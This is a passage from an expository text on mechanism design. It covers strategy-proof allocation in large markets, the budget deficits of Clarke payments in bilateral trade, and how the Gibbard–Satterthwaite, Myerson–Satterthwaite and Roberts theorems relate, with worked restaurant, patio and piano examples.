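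The planner can also keep strategy-proofness at every market size and accept a loss that shrinks as the market grows. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (2026), the planner assigns tasks with a rule designed for an infinitely large market. If we replace each agent with more and more copies whose preferences are drawn independently, the average result per copy approaches the best achievable in the planner's original problem.

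Adding people doesn't always help. In one rule studied in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026), workers buy tasks with budgets that depend on everybody's reports. With two tasks, the workers who value the first task most relative to the second get the first. A worker who prefers the first task but ranks too low in this order can get it by exaggerating that preference, however many workers there are. As the group grows, the prices stabilize but the budgets don't. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* finds that participants who keep a fixed share of a growing market can also keep gaining from manipulation.

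A large market also changes the planner's cost of efficient trade. Suppose $n$ sellers own one piano each, $n$ buyers want one, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Under Clarke's payments, each buyer who trades pays the highest value among the people who end up without a piano, and each seller who trades receives the lowest value among the people who end up with one. The planner pays the difference, which averages $1/(2n+1)$ per trade, and there are $n/2$ trades on average.

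| Sellers and buyers | Average gain from trade | Average deficit | Deficit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 10 of each | 2.38 | 0.238 | 0.048 |
| 100 of each | 24.9 | 0.249 | 0.005 |

As the number of people grows, the deficit shrinks to a tiny share of the gain, but the total deficit rises towards ¼. In the worst case, when every buyer's value is 1 and every seller's cost is 0, the planner must add $n$.

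Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, look for efficient strategy-proof rules with the smallest worst-case deficit. They require only that people expect not to lose once they know their own value. For one buyer and one seller, the best rule gives each trader the whole gain from trade plus 1/8, minus what the other would gain by trading at a price of 1/2. The gain from trade never exceeds the sum of the two traders' gains at that price, so the deficit is at most 1/4, compared with 1 under Clarke's payments. The drawback is that a trader can lose in particular cases. For example, if the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both 0, the buyer pays 3/8 and gets nothing of value.

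No such rule can lower the average deficit, but Le and colleagues prove that the gap between the smallest possible worst-case deficit and the average shrinks exponentially as the number of traders grows. In the piano example with many traders, a budget of about ¼ therefore covers the deficit at every profile, however many pianos change hands.

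## How do these results relate to Gibbard–Satterthwaite and Myerson–Satterthwaite?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting, the Green–Laffont theorem covers group decisions with payments, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers trade. In all three, a reason to be honest conflicts with something else the planner wants, but the assumptions differ:

| Theorem | Possible types | Payments | Budget balance | Participation | Honesty must be best | Conclusion |
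|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Any strict ranking of three or more outcomes | None | Does not arise | Not required | Whatever the others report | If every outcome can win, there is a dictator |
| Green–Laffont | Any value for each outcome | Allowed | Required | Not required | Whatever the others report | No rule always picks the outcome with the highest total value |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | Any cost and value in two overlapping intervals | Allowed | Required | Required on average, given one's own type | On average | No rule arranges a sale exactly when the value exceeds the cost |

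Of these theorems, only Myerson–Satterthwaite still holds under the weaker Bayesian standard. The expected-effect payments then balance the budget for the patio, and a voting rule need not be dictatorial. Suppose Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to have any of the six rankings of the restaurants. The planner books Ann's favourite if both or neither of them list their other two restaurants in alphabetical order, and Bob's favourite otherwise. Whatever Ann reports, she expects to decide half the time, so she does best to name her true favourite and gains nothing by reordering the rest. The same is true of Bob. The rule is efficient and has no dictator, but it depends on these exact beliefs.

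Myerson–Satterthwaite needs a participation condition because its incentive requirement is weak. If honesty must be best whatever the other trader reports, efficient trade with balanced payments is impossible on overlapping intervals even when neither trader may refuse. Only Groves payments then make honesty best under efficient trade, and they balance only if the mixed difference of the gains is always 0. With costs of 0 and 6 and values of 4 and 10, for example, it is 10 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 2. The traders' rents exceeded the gain by the same amount when Ann's cost was 0 and Bob's value was 10.

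### Does either theorem imply the other?

Gibbard–Satterthwaite is not a special case of Myerson–Satterthwaite, because nobody owns the restaurants at the start and there is no money. The conclusions also differ, since dictatorships are efficient and strategy-proof in the restaurant setting, whereas no rule satisfies all of Myerson–Satterthwaite's conditions.

Gibbard–Satterthwaite doesn't apply to trading problems, because it requires every ranking of the outcomes to be possible. A trading problem has far more than three outcomes if we count payments, since a sale at 4 and a sale at 5 are then different outcomes, but many rankings of them are impossible. Suppose the outcomes are a sale at 4, 5 or 6, and no sale. Bob always prefers a lower price, so his possible rankings differ only in where they place "no sale", which leaves four of the 24 rankings. Ann always prefers a higher price, so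 she also has four. Bob also doesn't care what other people pay or receive. With preferences restricted like this, the pivotal mechanism can produce many combinations of decisions and payments, and it is strategy-proof without a dictator.

When every ranking is possible, a proof can always introduce someone who ranks any two chosen outcomes first and second, which is how Gibbard's proof holds a vote between Thai and Indian. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, point out that such intermediate types may not exist when there are payments. For example, someone who values a patio at 1 and someone who values it at 4 both prefer receiving 10 without a patio to having a patio and no money. A third type who likes the money at least as much, compared with every alternative, as the first person does must value the patio at no more than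 1. A type who likes the patio at least as much, compared with every alternative, as the second person does must value it at no less than 4, so no type can meet both conditions.

Assuming that people want more money is not enough to avoid a result like Gibbard–Satterthwaite. *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, by Ma, Meir and Parkes, studies people who always prefer to pay less, but whose dislike of paying may depend on the outcome, for example because one restaurant charges today and another next month. With two agents and at least three outcomes, the paper proves that a deterministic strategy-proof rule must have a dictator if it never pays the agents and always gives them a shared favourite for free.

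Clarke's payments meet these conditions without a dictator when preferences are quasi-linear. Suppose Ann ranks Thai first, Indian second and French last, and Bob likes Indian best when all three are free. Bob pays what Ann loses by not having Thai, so French costs him more than Indian. If his preferences are quasi-linear, he still prefers Indian to French at those prices. But if he especially hates paying at the Indian restaurant, he may choose French despite its higher price. Ann won't choose French, because she can have Indian, Bob's favourite, for free. A strategy-proof rule must give each of them the best option at the prices they face, and here no restaurant is best for both.

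### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 what replaces dictatorship when payments are possible and preferences are quasi-linear. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe the result as the counterpart of Gibbard–Satterthwaite. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, each agent may attach any number to each outcome, and every outcome can win. If some payments make the rule strategy-proof, there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, and fixed bonuses $\kappa(a)$ such that the planner always chooses an outcome $a$ that maximises

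$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i(a) + \kappa(a),$$

where $v_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s value for $a$. Economists call such rules affine maximisers. Equal weights without bonuses give surplus efficiency, as Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, points out, and putting all the weight on one person gives a dictatorship. Payments therefore add a whole range of rules between the dictatorships.

In the original dinner example, Thai is worth $30 to Ann and $5 to Bob, and Indian is worth $20 to Ann and $25 to Bob. If Ann's weight is 3 and Bob's is 1, Thai scores 95 and Indian 85, so Thai wins. Bob loses $20 of value, but Ann's weight reduces her charge to a third of that, about $6.67. She is willing to pay it because Thai is worth $10 more to her than Indian. With equal weights, Thai would cost her the full $20, so she would settle for Indian. Adding a bonus to an outcome's score has the same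 effect as adding an agent whose values everybody knows.

The theorem excludes many reasonable aims, such as making the smaller of the two values as large as possible. With the same numbers, a planner with this aim would book Indian, where the smaller value is 20 instead of 5. If Ann's values were $10 for Thai and $1 for Indian, the planner would book Thai, where the smaller value is 5 instead of 1. Let $p$ be the extra amount Ann must pay for Thai, which can depend only on Bob's report. In the first case she must not gain by reporting the second pair of values, so $p$ is at least 10. In the second she must not gain by reporting the first pair, so $p$ is at most 9, and no payment works. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, derives the general condition from two opposite lies like these. If a change in one agent's report changes the outcome, that agent's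 reported value for the new outcome must not have fallen relative to their reported value for the old one.

### Why do two outcomes allow more?

With two outcomes, this condition is enough for strategy-proofness, and many rules other than weighted sums satisfy it. Marchant and Mishra (2014), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, give an example that we can apply to the kitchen. Let $d_A$ be how much more Ann values red than blue, and $d_B$ the same for Bob, with negative numbers for a preference for blue. The planner paints the kitchen red if

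$$d_A^3 + d_B \ge 0.$$

If Bob's $d_B$ is −8, Ann gets red when it is worth at least 2 more to her than blue, and she pays 2. If Ann's $d_A$ is 3, Bob gets blue only if it is worth more than 27 more to him than red, and he then pays 27. Each faces a price they can't influence, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But Ann's influence grows with the strength of her preference, which is impossible under fixed weights.

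Applying the same formula to each pair of restaurants produces a cycle. Suppose Ann values Thai at 2, Indian at 1 and French at 0, while Bob values them at 0, 2 and 4.

| Pair | Ann's difference, cubed | Bob's difference | Sum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai against Indian | 1 | −2 | −1 | Indian |
| Indian against French | 1 | −2 | −1 | French |
| Thai against French | 8 | −4 | 4 | Thai |

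Ann's two steps of 1 count for 1 each, but her single step of 2 counts for 8. Under fixed weights, the scores for the two steps always add up to the score for the single step, so no cycle can arise. Mishra and Sen's proof depends on the same point. They show that a strategy-proof rule's choice between two outcomes can't depend on anyone's value for a third. If the rule also treats all outcomes alike, these comparisons form a consistent ranking, and only weighted sums produce a ranking that meets their other conditions. Arrow's theorem served the same purpose for votes between pairs of restaurants.

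When values are bounded, the theorem's conclusion can fail for rules that favour some outcomes. In an example that Mishra and Sen reproduce, two people value three outcomes between 0 and 1. In restaurant terms, the planner subtracts 1.5 from Thai's total and picks the outcome with the highest result, except that French wins if Ann prefers it to Indian by at least 0.5 and Bob prefers Indian to French by at least 0.5, even if Indian has the higher total. Suitable payments make this rule strategy-proof. In the exceptional cases, Ann values French at more than 0.5, while Thai's reduced total is always below 0.5, so Thai can't win. The planner is then choosing between two outcomes, and other rules are possible when there are only two.

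### Payments that change nothing

Roberts' theorem does not require the payments to balance. Laffont and Maskin found that requiring balance can make payments useless. In their model, the planner chooses the size of a public good, such as a patio, between 0 and 1, and each agent's value rises up to a favourite size and then falls. They consider rules that respond smoothly enough to the reports, choose the shared favourite when everyone has the same preferences, and shift the chosen size by the same amount as the preferences when these all shift together.

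If the rule must also be strategy-proof and balanced and treat people alike, it has to always choose the favourite in a fixed position, such as the smallest, the median or the largest. Payments don't affect the decision and can be zero. These rules are Moulin's median rules with every phantom voter at one of the two ends.

If the planner instead requires that everyone be willing to participate and never adds money, the only rule left is to build the smallest of people's favourite sizes, even if the rule may treat people differently. At that size, each person's value is still rising or has just peaked, so nobody would rather have no patio.

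### Two routes to the same profile

In all of these proofs, incentive constraints limit how the outcome can change when one person's type changes. Two different sequences of such changes that end at the same type profile may require different outcomes there.

Laffont and Maskin made this exact in 1980 for types and decisions that vary smoothly. Let $K$ be the size of the patio, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ the two types, and $t_A$ the money Ann receives. If honesty is best for her, a tiny change in her report can't raise her payoff, so

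$$\frac{\partial t_A}{\partial \theta_A} = -\frac{\partial v_A}{\partial K}\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial \theta_A}.$$

This one equation replaces all the constraints against small lies. Integrating it gives Groves payments, and the amount that depends only on Bob's report appears as the constant of integration. The same equation holds for Bob. If the payments balance, Ann receives exactly what Bob pays, so Bob's equation also determines how her payment changes with his type:

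$$\frac{\partial t_A}{\partial \theta_B} = \frac{\partial v_B}{\partial K}\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial \theta_B}.$$

For the quadratic values $\theta K - K^2/2$, where the best size is the average of the two types, both right sides equal $(\theta_B - \theta_A)/4$. If both types start at 0 and we raise Ann's to 4 and then Bob's to 4, the payment Ann receives falls by 2 at each step. If we raise Bob's type first, it rises by 2 at each step. She would therefore have to receive both 4 less and 4 more than at the start. The gap of 8 equals the mixed difference of the total value.

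The earlier contradictions have the same form:

| Problem | Where the routes meet | One route requires | The other requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromise on Indian food | Both rank Indian last | French | Thai |
| A sale with costs 0 or 6 and values 4 or 10 | Cost 0, value 10 | A price of at most 4 | A price of at least 6 |
| A patio of adjustable size | Both types are 4 | Ann's payment is 4 lower | Ann's payment is 4 higher |

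With a third person, balance no longer determines how Ann's payment changes with Bob's type, because Cat can absorb the difference. Laffont and Maskin's general condition therefore takes a derivative with respect to every agent's type:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial^{\,n-1}}{\partial \theta_{-i}}\left[\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial K}\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial \theta_i}\right] = 0,$$

where $\partial\theta_{-i}$ means differentiating once with respect to each of the other agents' types. With three agents and the same kind of values, the bracket for Ann is $(2\theta_A - \theta_B - \theta_C)/9$. Differentiating it with respect to both Bob's and Cat's types gives zero, and the same holds for the others, so payments can balance. For a yes-or-no decision, the derivatives don't exist where the planner switches from one outcome to the other, so we have to compare whole steps instead, as the mixed differences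 do.

### Where does the analogy stop?

Under the Bayesian standard, a disagreement between two routes at one profile doesn't prove impossibility, because gains at other profiles may cover the shortfall, as they did with costs of 0 or 6 and values of 4 or 10. The proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore has to cover all types at once, rather than list a few constraints at a few profiles.

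In the two theorems with payments, the planner runs a deficit that somebody outside the group could cover. Gibbard–Satterthwaite has no such deficit. If someone offered Ann and Bob money to accept each other's choice of restaurant, the planner could use payments, and the theorem would no longer apply.
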